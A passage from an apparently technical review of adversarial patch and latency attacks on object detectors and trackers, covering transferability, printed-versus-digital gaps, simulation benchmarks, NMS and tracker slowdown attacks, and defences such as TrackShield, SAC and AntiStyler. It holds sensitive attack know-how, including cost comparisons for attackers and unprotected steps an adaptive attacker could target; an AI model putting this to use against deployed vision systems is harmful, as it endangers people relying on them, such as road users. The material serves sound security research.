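Huang, Chen and colleagues used YOLOv2 to make a patch with their method, T-SEA, and tested it on seven other detectors. They counted each detector's output on clean images as correct, so clean mAP was 100. A plain grey patch lowered the average mAP across the seven detectors to about 75, the 2019 patch method of Thys and colleagues lowered it to 36.5, and T-SEA lowered it to 9.2.

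Nearly three-quarters of that improvement came from two mundane changes, which the researchers made first. They adjusted how quickly the optimisation slowed down and used a smaller patch during training, which brought the average down from 36.5 to 16.6. The three random changes accounted for the rest. The choice of source model also made a large difference. T-SEA left the other detectors with an average mAP of 40.3 when the source was YOLOv3, and 47.9 when it was the small version of YOLOv3. Someone with only one model can therefore make a highly transferable patch, but may have trouble knowing in advance whether it is the right model.

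The part of T-SEA that alters the detector does not work directly on transformers, and all eight detectors in the main tests were older convolutional models. The physical evidence for T-SEA is a simple demonstration in which a patch shown on an iPad hid a person from YOLOv5 and SSD.

Newer attacks have extended transfer to more recent detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports patches that remained effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR2. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer among YOLO versions, and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimises against two detectors together, which takes more computation, and reports substantial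 effects on detectors and datasets not used in the optimisation.

Transfer is incomplete even within the YOLO family. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), patches built from coloured cells lowered average precision across YOLO models by a mean of about 0.37 compared with harmless reference patterns. Bayer, Becker and colleagues tested their patches on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 and found that patches optimised against hardened detectors often transferred better than ordinary patches. To get that improvement, the attacker also has to train the hardened detectors.

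Classifier patches still work poorly against detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, patches not optimised for detection lowered mAP on COCO by only 3 to 4.4 points across five detectors. Adding natural image noise produced much larger drops, for example from 36.7 to 15.9 for YOLOv8. But the comparison has no results for noise alone, so it doesn't show how much the patch contributed to those drops.

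### What changes when the patch is printed

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared printed patches with digital copies in a small indoor scene containing objects such as a bottle, a cup, a plant and a tennis racket. One patch targeted YOLOv3 and was meant to suppress detections anywhere in the scene. The other targeted YOLOv5 and had to overlap the object it was meant to hide. They varied one condition at a time and kept the camera exposure fixed when they changed the brightness.

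Size, distance and rotation had similar effects on printed and digital patches, although the digital patch was stronger. Larger patches hid more, and the YOLOv3 patch stopped affecting the tennis racket when it was about 400 pixels away. The patch still worked when rotated up to about 40° around two axes but failed beyond 20° around the third.

The overlapping patch could be more fragile. When it faced the camera, it lowered the detector's confidence in the racket from 0.92 to 0.13, but a 30° tilt in one direction raised the confidence to 0.77. The bottle stayed hidden at the same tilt.

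Lighting affected the printed patch more. The patch stopped working when the scene became so bright that parts of the image turned pure white, and also under coloured light from roughly blue to violet. The digital patch kept working at every brightness tested and under those same colours.

The reported discrepancy of up to 64% comes from one of these coloured-light comparisons. YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 with the printed patch under a real coloured lamp, and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation of that scene. The difference of 0.26 is 65% of 0.40, and the reported figure is 64% presumably because the researchers rounded the mAP values. A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the digital test made the patch look much more effective than it was. The figure doesn't mean that printed patches fail 64% of the time or lose 64% of their strength on average.

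Part of the discrepancy may come from the digital imitation of the lamp's light. Schack and colleagues chose the colour settings with a small neural network trained on only 23 photographs, and they concluded that colour adjustments alone could not fully reproduce the lamp's effect. The digital colour changes also made YOLO's performance fluctuate, so the patch may not be responsible for the whole drop to 0.14. The experiment is good evidence that simple colour changes are a poor substitute for real light, but it gives little indication of how large the gap would be in other places.

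The best place for a patch can also differ between digital and physical tests. Woo and Lee tried one patch on a car's roof and another made of three strips around the car. The strips worked better in digital tests, reducing the detector's objectness score by 85.5% on average, but the roof patch did better in physical tests because it stayed consistently visible. Adding simulated weather to the training didn't reliably help. An attacker who relied on the digital results would have printed the less effective design, which is an inconvenient mistake at this size, since the roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and the strips were 3.2 metres long.

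*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also found that even its best patches were sensitive to lighting, the wearer's pose and the wearer's position relative to the camera. In digital tests, its patches transferred well to some unseen detectors and poorly to others, and printing made the poor transfer worse.

Physical trials are often too small to measure the loss precisely. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patterns seen from almost directly overhead, and its physical trial used a diecast model car indoors. The simulated rate was 0.121 and the upper bound on the physical rate was 0.133, so the data were consistent with either no gap or a large one. Even Zheng and colleagues took only 540 physical frames for their large benchmark.

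### Simulators and benchmarks in place of physical trials

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) moved the tests into a simulator, CARLA, mainly because physical trials take a lot of time and labour and because it is nearly impossible to photograph two patches from exactly the same angle under the same sky. In CARLA, they could repeat a scene exactly and change only the attack. They compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations, varying the weather, the sun's position, the distance and the viewing angle. Their controls were clean objects and objects covered with random noise.

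Their attack success rate is the relative fall in a detector's score. If a detector finds 80% of cars without a patch and 60% with one, the rate is 25%. This rate is hard to compare with results from studies that count how many detected objects disappear, though in this example the two would agree if the patch never led the detector to find a car it had missed.

The benchmark uses cars and people rendered in the CARLA simulator and loads the attack patterns directly into it, so it doesn't test the effects of the printer, the paper or a real camera. Lian and colleagues also used existing patterns instead of optimising new ones for all 48 detectors, so a low success rate could simply mean that a pattern transferred badly.

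REAP uses real photographs and simulates only the patch. Hingun and colleagues marked 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street images and worked out each sign's angle and lighting, so their software can tilt a patch to match the sign and adjust its brightness and contrast. For comparison, they also ran the kind of test common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a background photograph and rotates it slightly. The table shows the share of previously detected signs that the patch made a detector miss or mislabel in the benchmark's 11-group version.

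| Detector without a defence | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large attack used two patches of 10 by 20 inches. The simpler test overstated every success rate, by as much as 50 percentage points for the small patch on YOLOF. It was also a poor indicator of which signs were most vulnerable. Much of the difference came from lighting. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

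Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. That seems right for small patches made with the attacks they used, RP2 and DPatch. Their conclusion is less reassuring for large patches, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and for stronger attacks developed since.

REAP is also limited in the area where *Breaking the Illusion* found the largest discrepancy. It adjusts the whole patch with two numbers, one for brightness and one for contrast, applied to all three colour channels, so it can't reproduce the light of a coloured lamp, a reflection or a shadow across half a sign. The researchers checked the method's realism against 44 pairs of photographs, which is useful but covers only 11 signs in four settings.

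*AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real scene and tests one fixed patch in it under different viewing conditions. This is closer to what an attacker faces, since a printed patch can't adapt to each new view. The paper also points out that training a patch on random transformations does not solve the problem of evaluating it. A patch may do well on average over thousands of random views and still fail on the few that a particular camera records.

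### Which kinds of scale are cheap for an attacker

Once the patch is in place, extra frames require no more computation from the attacker, but the defender has to process each one. Suppose a defence takes 10 ms per frame on hardware comparable to the attacker's. At 30 frames per second, defending one camera for about 12 hours uses as much processor time as making a patch that took the attacker 3.5 hours. With 100 cameras, the defender uses that much every seven minutes.

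Attacking many cameras costs little more than attacking one if they run the same detector and see the patch from similar angles. A company that installs one model at thousands of sites therefore lets an attacker reuse the same file at all of them. Extra copies require only printing and labour, but hiding ten people generally takes ten patches because each patch affects only a limited area.

Optimising a patch against more detectors takes longer, but the extra time is usually manageable. Using five models instead of one takes about five times as long, or roughly 18 hours at the speed Bayer, Becker and colleagues report. T-SEA may avoid some of that extra time. The harder problem is that an attacker can't be sure a patch will work on an unknown detector without testing it there.

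Making a patch work in more physical conditions is the expensive part. An attacker can add thousands of simulated angles and lighting levels to the training for little money, but the weather experiments by Woo and Lee show that this doesn't always help. To find out whether the patch works at dusk, on a creased shirt or from across a road, the attacker still has to print it and film it in those conditions, and a single day of filming could easily take longer than computing the patch. A patch that has to work reliably in many places needs most of these trials, though an attacker who needs to get past one camera once may be able to skip them.

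## Attacks made in real time and attacks on speed itself

An attacker who prints a universal patch finishes computing it before the camera records anything, but one who fits a perturbation (a change to the pixels) to the current frame has to finish before that frame is out of date. Other attackers try to slow the system down so that its results, correct or not, arrive too late to be useful.

### Perturbing a frame before it passes

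*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 40 or 60 optimisation steps to fit a perturbation to a single frame. If each step takes 10 ms, only three fit into the frame budget at 30 frames per second, and the full attack takes 400 or 600 ms. By then, 12 or 18 newer frames have arrived and a car at 60 km/h has moved about 7 or 10 metres.

Some measured times are much longer. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took about three minutes to perturb a batch of 16 images on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, or 11 seconds per image. In the same paper's tests, an older method, Daedalus, took about 145 minutes for ten images. The attacker also has to get the result into the frame. This is easy with access to the pixel stream. Without that access, the attacker needs a projector or a screen, and the target camera has to photograph the pattern, which adds delay.

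A pattern prepared in advance avoids the deadline but is usually weaker than one fitted to the input. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on spiking networks, which process brief pulses. Perturbations fitted to each input multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6, while a single prepared perturbation multiplied it by 1.09 to 1.24.

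*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. An offline stage prepares a starting point, and an online stage adjusts it to the current input in the little time available. Video should suit this method because neighbouring frames are similar, so the last perturbation is probably a good starting point for the next.

Another option is to train a generator, a second neural network that turns a frame into a perturbation in a single pass. If the pass takes 10 ms, it fits within the frame budget. DeepPerform, a method in the survey by Gu and colleagues, uses a generator to produce inputs that slow down networks with variable running times, though its purpose is to test those networks before deployment.

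An attacker can use a screen to change the patch during an attack. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a car and switched between prepared patches according to the camera's position. The attacker has to know roughly where the camera is, but choosing a stored pattern takes almost no computation. TPatch, the sound-triggered attack mentioned earlier, offers simpler control by letting the attacker decide when the patch takes effect.

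Prepared patterns therefore seem more practical for most physical attacks. Fitting a perturbation to each frame makes more sense for an attacker who already controls the pixel stream and has a fast processor.

### How false boxes slow down NMS

A latency attack is meant to slow a system down rather than cause errors, although it often does both. The usual target in a detector is non-maximum suppression (NMS), because extra boxes slow NMS down but don't change the neural network's running time.

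NMS compares the highest-scoring box with the other n − 1 boxes. If no box overlaps another enough to be deleted, the next box needs n − 2 comparisons, the one after that n − 3, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 49,995,000 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many boxes can mean about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, describe this worst case as factorial, which is far too high. Chen and colleagues measured the time on real hardware and found that it grew with the square of the number of boxes, once there were enough boxes to outweigh the fixed overhead. They approximated it as

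T = s(|C|² + |B| · |C|)

where C is the set of boxes entering NMS, B is the set that survives, and s depends on the hardware. B can't be larger than C, so keeping every box alive at most doubles the time. An attacker gains much more by getting extra boxes past the confidence threshold than by preventing them from overlapping.

Phantom Sponges uses one prepared perturbation that covers the whole frame. Shapira and colleagues applied it to 15 driving clips and ran YOLOv5 on them. The time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, almost entirely because NMS went from 3 to 40.5 ms, and the speed fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The attacked video took about 2.5 times as long, an increase of about 150% rather than the 251% they report.

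That perturbation was also easy to notice from its effects. In tests on still images, the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a gentler version, it found 77% of them, but the total time increased by only 45%. Either version might fail on an unknown detector, since the strong perturbation made for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4 at all. A perturbation optimised against all three slowed each of them.

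Overload also changes the whole frame, but fits the perturbation to each image. Chen and colleagues tested it on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. The average time per image rose from 23 to 230 ms when every image was adversarial. When one image in four was adversarial, the average was still 81 ms, or about 12 frames per second. An attacker therefore doesn't have to alter every frame to overload a camera system.

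### Why the slowdown depends on hardware and settings

Parallel hardware reduces the effect because most comparisons are independent. A GPU can calculate the overlaps of thousands of pairs of boxes at once. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the number of boxes, but the time per comparison is much smaller. On an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, Overload raised the time from 16 to 54 ms, a factor of 3.4 instead of 10.

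Limiting the number of boxes also helps, provided the limit applies before NMS. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the 2025 study EVADE found that YOLOv5 can pass at most about 25,000 candidate boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 about 8,000. YOLOv8's smaller maximum reduces the most comparisons NMS might have to make from 312 million to 32 million. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but delayed YOLOv8 by less than 500 ms.

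EVADE also found that when NMS runs on a GPU, the attacks can't produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. This is consistent with the results for Overload, because a delay of 54 ms is harmless if the system has 100 ms per frame but too long for a 30-frame-per-second camera.

Many detectors also limit the number of boxes that NMS outputs, typically to 300. This limit does not reduce the work NMS has to do, but it does protect later processing steps. With a strict limit before NMS, false boxes with high scores can displace the boxes of real objects. Stopping NMS after a fixed time does not help if the system then has no result for the frame, because that is what the attacker wanted.

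Other defences try to prevent the flood of false boxes. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents a defence that trains the detector to produce fewer of them, and claims it is the first designed specifically to protect object detectors against latency attacks. Another method resizes each image vertically by a random amount, and reportedly reduced NMS time by up to 90% on one attacked YOLOv5 model.

### How false boxes build up in a tracker

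In many systems, a tracker links the detector's boxes across frames so that a person keeps the same identity while walking through the scene. It predicts where each known object should be, compares these predictions with the new boxes, and chooses the best matches. With T tracks and D boxes, it compares up to T × D pairs, and choosing the matches can take even longer when T and D are large.

Limiting the number of boxes per frame isn't enough to protect a tracker's speed, because trackers keep records of objects that briefly disappear. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this. If a detector outputs at most 500 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a lost track for 30 frames, up to 15,000 false tracks could accumulate. The tracker would then have to process 7.5 million pairs of tracks and boxes in each frame.

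SlowTrack divides the image into regions. It creates false boxes in one region for several frames, until the tracker accepts them as new objects, then moves to another region. Before the first tracks expire, it briefly recreates their boxes so that the tracker keeps them. The perturbation must therefore change over time, which is difficult with a printed pattern but could suit a screen or projector.

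Ma and colleagues mainly altered the whole frame, but they also ran a preliminary digital test with a patch. The table compares their results for the tracker SORT, which used detections from YOLOv5, with those of the attacks on NMS. Their normal time and the patch result were calculated from the relative increases they report.

| Attack | Area altered | Hardware | Normal time per frame | Time under attack | Slowdown |
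|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges, Shapira and colleagues | Whole frame | Quadro T1000 or Core i7 | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms | 2.5 times |
| Overload, Chen and colleagues | Whole frame | Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10 times |
| Overload, Chen and colleagues | Whole frame | A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 times |
| SlowTrack, Ma and colleagues | Whole frame | RTX 2080 Ti | about 21 ms | 1,082 ms | 52 times |
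| SlowTrack, Ma and colleagues | Patch | RTX 2080 Ti | about 21 ms | about 1,700 ms | 83 times |

The patch slowed the system more than the whole-frame noise did, probably because the noise had to stay faint while the patch could use any pixel values. But this result doesn't show that a printed patch would work. Ma and colleagues also left the patch's size and position for later study.

In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 95% of 80 runs with the delays caused by SlowTrack, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks on the detector alone. The experiment added the measured delays to the driving software instead of running the attack inside the simulator, so it is better evidence that long delays are dangerous than that an attacker could cause them on a road.

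The physical evidence comes mainly from projectors. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected perturbations into driving scenes and filmed them from the position of an approaching car. The perception system took 2.5 seconds per frame on average and held 1,918 tracks. A projector can cover a larger area than a sticker and can change the pattern, though it presumably works best in the dark.

A patch can also slow some image classifiers. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes SlowFormer, a universal patch that can cover as little as 2% of an image. It targets transformers that save time by skipping unimportant parts of the image, and makes them process nearly all of it. The attack can't make these models slower than they would be if they skipped nothing.

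### What changes when a detector has no NMS

YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR have no NMS stage for an attacker to overload, and they do the same amount of work on every image. Gu and colleagues tested them in *TrackFlood* on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer than the NX, and the detectors' running time under attack stayed within 1% of normal.

The tracker, ByteTrack, still slowed down. The researchers prepared one whole-frame perturbation for each detector, which changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and tested it on 593 driving frames. For YOLOv10, the average number of boxes rose from 5.9 to 14.2, and ByteTrack's running time rose from 2.26 to 3.60 ms. The detector and tracker together took 1.24 times as long, an increase of little more than a millisecond.

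At this strength, the attack was more of a warning than a practical threat. In separate tests, the system with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long in total and never missed a 33 ms deadline. At 32 brightness levels, YOLOv10 with the tracker OC-SORT took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. In these tests, the detector and tracker ran one after the other. If they run at the same time on different processors, a slower tracker adds latency but doesn't reduce throughput until it takes longer than the detector.

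Limiting the number of boxes that reach the tracker restored most of the lost speed. With RT-DETR, a limit of 10 boxes reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but on clean frames it kept only 42% of the boxes. Avoiding a delay of a few per cent does not justify losing more than half of the normal detections, though a limit could be worthwhile against a much stronger attack.

### TrackShield and the cost of its limits

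Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the limits inside the tracker, where false tracks build up. ByteTrack matches tracks and boxes in three stages, and TrackShield limits both numbers at each stage:

- The first stage handles confident detections and allows 24 tracks and 20 boxes, or 480 pairs.
- The second tries less certain boxes and allows 4 tracks and 19 boxes, or 76 pairs.
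- The third checks recently created tracks and allows 2 tracks and 4 boxes, or 8 pairs.

The total is 564 candidate pairs per frame, however many false boxes the attacker creates. The researchers set each limit just above the level that 99% of clean frames from the same video stayed within.

TrackShield also looks for unusual growth in the number of tracks and unusually few matches. After an isolated alarm, it limits the number of new tracks. If at least three of the last five frames look suspicious, it deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: young age, few matches, and low confidence. Every new track is young and has no matches yet, so during a long alarm this rule deletes all new tracks, including those of real people.

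The tests used YOLOX-S with ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The attack was a version of SlowTrack with no limit on the strength of its whole-frame perturbation.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Time within which 99% of frames finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Normal video, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms |
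| Attack, limits on pairs only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms |

TrackShield adds about 1 ms to the processing time of a normal frame. Under attack, it reduced the share of frames taking more than 50 ms from 100% to 0.7%. The researchers chose 50 ms because the system was already too slow for a 33 ms deadline on normal video, so these results don't show that the system could keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera.

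The defended system ran on time, but in a separate accuracy test its tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects during the attack. Without the defence, the tracker missed 8,263 but also reported 189,508 objects that weren't there. TrackShield removed almost all of these false objects but did not recover the real ones. On-time results with almost no objects in them may still be useful if the car treats them as a fault and slows down, but they could be worse than a delay if it treats them as an empty road.

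On normal video, tracking accuracy fell only from 57.6 to 56.5 on MOTA, a score that subtracts missed objects, false objects and identity mistakes from 100. But the accuracy test used different detector settings and looser limits than the speed test, allowing 1,986 pairs per frame instead of 564, so we can't infer from this small loss how accurate the tracker would be under the tighter limits. A more sensitive alarm setting reduced the score to 17.4 on normal video, so a badly chosen threshold could cause much of the harm an attacker would.

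The limits are most likely to cause trouble in crowded scenes. If 35 people are clearly visible and the first stage accepts only 20 boxes, TrackShield keeps the 20 with the highest confidence and discards the other 15 for that frame. Existing tracks that it leaves out stay in memory, but discarded boxes can't start new ones, so the tracker may ignore a newcomer until the crowd thins. Doubling every limit would leave more room for real people but quadruple the number of permitted pairs to 2,256.

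The busiest of the seven test videos normally had about 41.5 tracks, and the attack raised this to only 50.2 and slowed the system by 6%. TrackShield reduced the number to 4, which Gu and colleagues regard as possible over-suppression. They set the limits for each video from its own clean frames, so the tests don't show what would happen if a much larger crowd than usual arrived.

The limits protect only the matching of tracks and boxes. In a test with BoT-SORT, a tracker that also uses a neural network to compare people's appearance, TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds. The tracker spent almost all of the remaining time comparing appearances, which it does before the limits apply. An attacker who knew about TrackShield could target such unprotected steps, but the researchers did not test such an adaptive attack.

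## Defences that find the patch and remove it

Some defences act on the image before it reaches the detector, whereas TrackShield acts after the detector has produced false boxes. These defences look for the patch, cover or repaint it, and pass the cleaned image to an ordinary detector. Because the detector's parameters stay the same, an operator can add such a defence to a system that is already running.

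The cleaned image is

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x' + m ⊙ r

where x' is the patched image from the camera, m is the defence's guess at the mask (1 where it suspects a patch, 0 elsewhere), and r supplies the new pixel values, for instance plain grey. This is the attacker's formula applied a second time with a harmless pattern. If m matches the true mask exactly, the patch is gone, but whatever was behind it is still missing.

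The detector can't start until the cleaned image is ready, so the latency of a frame is

latency = t(locate) + t(repair) + t(detect)

At 30 frames per second, running the largest YOLO26 model on a T4 leaves about 21 ms for the first two steps, locating the patch and repairing the image. Locating has to run on every frame, because any frame could contain a patch. Some defences could keep ordinary frames fast by skipping the repair when they find nothing, but an attacker could then trigger a slow repair with any picture that looks suspicious enough.

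The mask doesn't have to cover the whole patch to be useful. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, took a patch that had reduced YOLOv2's AP@0.5 for people to 0.218 and covered some of its pixels at random. Covering half of them raised the figure to 0.722, and covering 90% raised it to 0.783, against 0.847 on clean images. This is encouraging for fast, crude methods, though a patch that was partly covered during its own training, as T-SEA's are, might lose less of its effect. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that average precision on the attacked objects is a better guide to how well a defence works than accuracy in locating patches.

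Defences for classifiers often find the patch by tracing which pixels most influenced the classifier's output. According to Lin and colleagues, this doesn't work for detectors, because a hiding patch looks much like ordinary background in a heat map of pixel influence. Detector defences therefore need some other sign that a region is suspicious.

### Gradients, entropy and activations

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), an early defence, relies on the fine, high-contrast detail in many patches. It measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, scales this gradient, g, to between 0 and 1, and averages it over overlapping blocks. It then multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ sets the strength of the smoothing, but only in blocks whose average exceeds a threshold.

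Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) ran LGS in *Segment and Complete* with blocks of 30 pixels, a threshold of 0.1 and a λ of 2.3. With these settings, a pixel in a suspicious block with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and one with a gradient of 0.44 or more turns black. The method needs only a few calculations per pixel, so its running time should grow in proportion to the size of the image. But it can darken a leafy hedge and miss a smooth patch. Liu and colleagues found that LGS visibly degraded the image, which also hurt detection when there was no patch.

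Jedi, a 2023 defence, looks for high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a region are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A plain grey region has an entropy of 0 bits, a region that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has 8 bits. Jedi uses a two-dimensional version that also accounts for each pixel's surroundings, and marks regions where the entropy is unusually high. It repeats this for blocks of several sizes, which adds computation.

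Jedi also includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, but published descriptions of its role differ. Lin and colleagues say it joins scattered pieces of the mask, while *DisPatch* describes it as filling in the masked area.

High entropy is a weak sign of a patch in a busy scene. In some of the examples that Lin and colleagues show, Jedi masked complicated background instead of the patch. In examples from *DisPatch*, Jedi located no patch but still weakened some attacks, because it shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The shrinking also made the detector miss a chair in one picture and report a stop sign that wasn't there in another.

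Attackers already have a reason to make patches smooth, because a total-variation penalty helps a pattern survive printing. The penalty also lowers the pattern's gradients and probably its entropy. Natural-looking patches are harder to defend against, and a better frequency threshold is unlikely to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues traced the difficulty to how the patches' data are distributed rather than to high frequencies, the more common explanation.

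Z-mask looks for excess activation inside the network instead of unusual pixels. It compares each activation a, the strength of a feature's response, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for clean images:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Z-mask combines evidence of unusually strong activations from shallow and deep layers and masks the matching part of the input. For example, if a feature normally averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an activation of 9 has a z-score of 4, which is suspicious. Z-mask needs the activations before it can mask anything, so the network has to process at least part of the frame twice. A patch that fooled the detector without unusually strong activations would get past it.

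### AntiStyler's search for a "random" style

Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *AntiStyler*, use a more elaborate statistic from style transfer, the technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of, say, Van Gogh. They noticed that adversarial regions and random noise have something in common in the early layers of a classifier, and they use it to find patches without training a new network. The method works as follows:

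1. It passes the image through the first four convolutional layers of VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of the classifier that the toaster sticker fooled.
2. For each layer, it computes a Gram matrix, whose entries are Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ. Fᵢₖ is the response of feature i at position k, so Gᵢⱼ is large when features i and j respond strongly in the same places. The sum discards the positions, which is why the matrix describes texture instead of objects.
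3. It computes the same matrices for an image of random noise. These have unusually large values, as do those of adversarial patches.
4. It alters the input image so that its matrices move away from those of the noise. This affects adversarial regions more than ordinary ones.
5. It keeps the pixels associated most strongly with the noise style, judged by how much they changed.
6. It tidies the mask with filters that widen the marked areas, shrink them again to remove specks, and blur them. A final threshold gives the finished mask.

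The fifth step thresholds the amount of change. On COCO, Yankelev and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.99, which presumably keeps the top 1%, or about 1,700 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. A clean image also has a top 1%, so the later filters have to remove most of those marks. On one set of clean images, mAP was 48.1 without any filters. Widening the marks lowered it to 32.8, and then shrinking them raised it to 49.1. With the whole series of filters, it was 51.6, the same as with no defence.

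The filters don't catch every mistake, and according to *AntiStyler*, the method sometimes masks noisy textures such as vegetation and vivid fabrics. On COCO this did little harm, and DETR's results on clean images improved slightly, because the wrongly masked areas were often far from the objects. But on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 77.9 to 74.7 for YOLOv4 and from 85.4 to 82.4 for YOLO11. Wrongly masked clothing could be part of the reason.

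AntiStyler needs no training, but it needs tuning. Yankelev and colleagues used separate validation images to choose its thresholds. Across four datasets, the cut-off for the change ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and the final threshold from 0.1 to 0.6. AntiStyler would probably need tuning again for a camera at a new site.

Yankelev and colleagues claim a speed of 10 to 12 frames per second. In their supplementary material, which doesn't name the GPU, the defence raises the time per image from 43.2 to 92.7 ms with Faster R-CNN and from 39.3 to 85.6 ms with DETR. The added 46 to 50 ms is more than the 33 ms available for each frame at 30 frames per second. On that GPU, the detector and defence together would just meet the 10 frames per second that Nguyen and colleagues cite for traffic monitoring.

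### Small networks trained to recognise patches

Researchers can train a network on examples to recognise patches, instead of choosing a statistic by hand. Segment and Complete (SAC), by Liu and colleagues, uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to gather context and then enlarges it to label every pixel. The U-Net gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and the software marks those above 0.5.

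The U-Net was trained in two stages. The first used 55,000 images for each dataset, with patches made against a detector. The second used patches made to fool the U-Net itself. Software places the patches and records their positions, so nobody has to label the images. The second stage doesn't involve the object detector, and the same U-Net worked with both Faster R-CNN and SSD.

Training for COCO took about three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti card and another eight hours on ten of them, or about 83 GPU-hours in total. A defender has to train only once, however many cameras use the result. Liu and colleagues give these training times but no time per frame.

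The "complete" part of the name refers to a correction for gaps in the mask. Suppose the patch is a square with sides of s pixels. SAC considers every possible square S of that size and counts the pixels where S and the U-Net's mask M disagree. It then covers every square for which

d(M, S) / s² ≤ γ

where d is the number of disagreeing pixels and γ is the tolerance. If the U-Net's mask is within this tolerance of the true patch, the final mask is certain to cover the whole patch. This is a guarantee about the correction, though, and nothing proves that the U-Net will be accurate enough.

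The correction covers slightly more than the patch even when the U-Net is right. SAC starts with a tolerance of 0.1. If the U-Net marks a patch of 100 by 100 pixels perfectly, a square shifted sideways by 5 pixels differs from it in 1,000 pixels, exactly 10% of the patch's area. SAC covers that square too, which adds a border of up to 5 pixels. If no square is within the tolerance, SAC raises the tolerance to 0.37, then 0.56, and so on for up to 15 values. At 0.37, the border could be 18 pixels wide.

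This search can take longest on frames with no patch. If the U-Net marks nothing, no square qualifies, and SAC tries all 15 tolerances for each of five patch sizes, or 75 combinations. Each takes time proportional to the number of pixels, so the search may still be quick, and the software could skip it when the mask is empty. But a speed test that used only patched images could miss this extra time.

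SAC fills the masked area with black, which can cause new errors. Liu and colleagues show a case in which SAC correctly found and removed the patch, but the detector then labelled the black rectangle a television. They say such blocks can also resemble traffic lights and suitcases. In other cases, the patch had covered the object, and the detector still missed the object after SAC removed the patch. SAC very rarely missed the patch entirely.

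A defender can also train the detector itself to detect patches. Liu and colleagues describe Ad-YOLO, a version of YOLOv2 with an extra class for adversarial patches, which it detects in the same way it detects people. This needs no separate search and adds only one score to the 85 numbers that an 80-class YOLOv2 model produces for each candidate box, so the final output grows by about 1%. However, Ad-YOLO doesn't remove the patch, so it still has to detect the person despite it. It also learns from the patches in its training data, and Lin and colleagues warn that defences of this kind often protect only against known attacks.

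NAPGuard, from 2024, is a patch detector aimed at natural-looking patches, such as one resembling a picture of an animal. It is designed to recognise the adversarial detail these patches share and ignore the natural content that varies between them. Running a second detector adds much more detection time than adding a patch class to the object detector. If both detectors were the same size and ran one after the other on the same GPU, detection time would double.

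### NutNet and clean image blocks

NutNet, the defence that Lin and colleagues developed, avoids depending on known patches by learning only what clean images look like. It uses an autoencoder with about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's U-Net. The autoencoder can be this small because it looks at one little block at a time. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the steps are:

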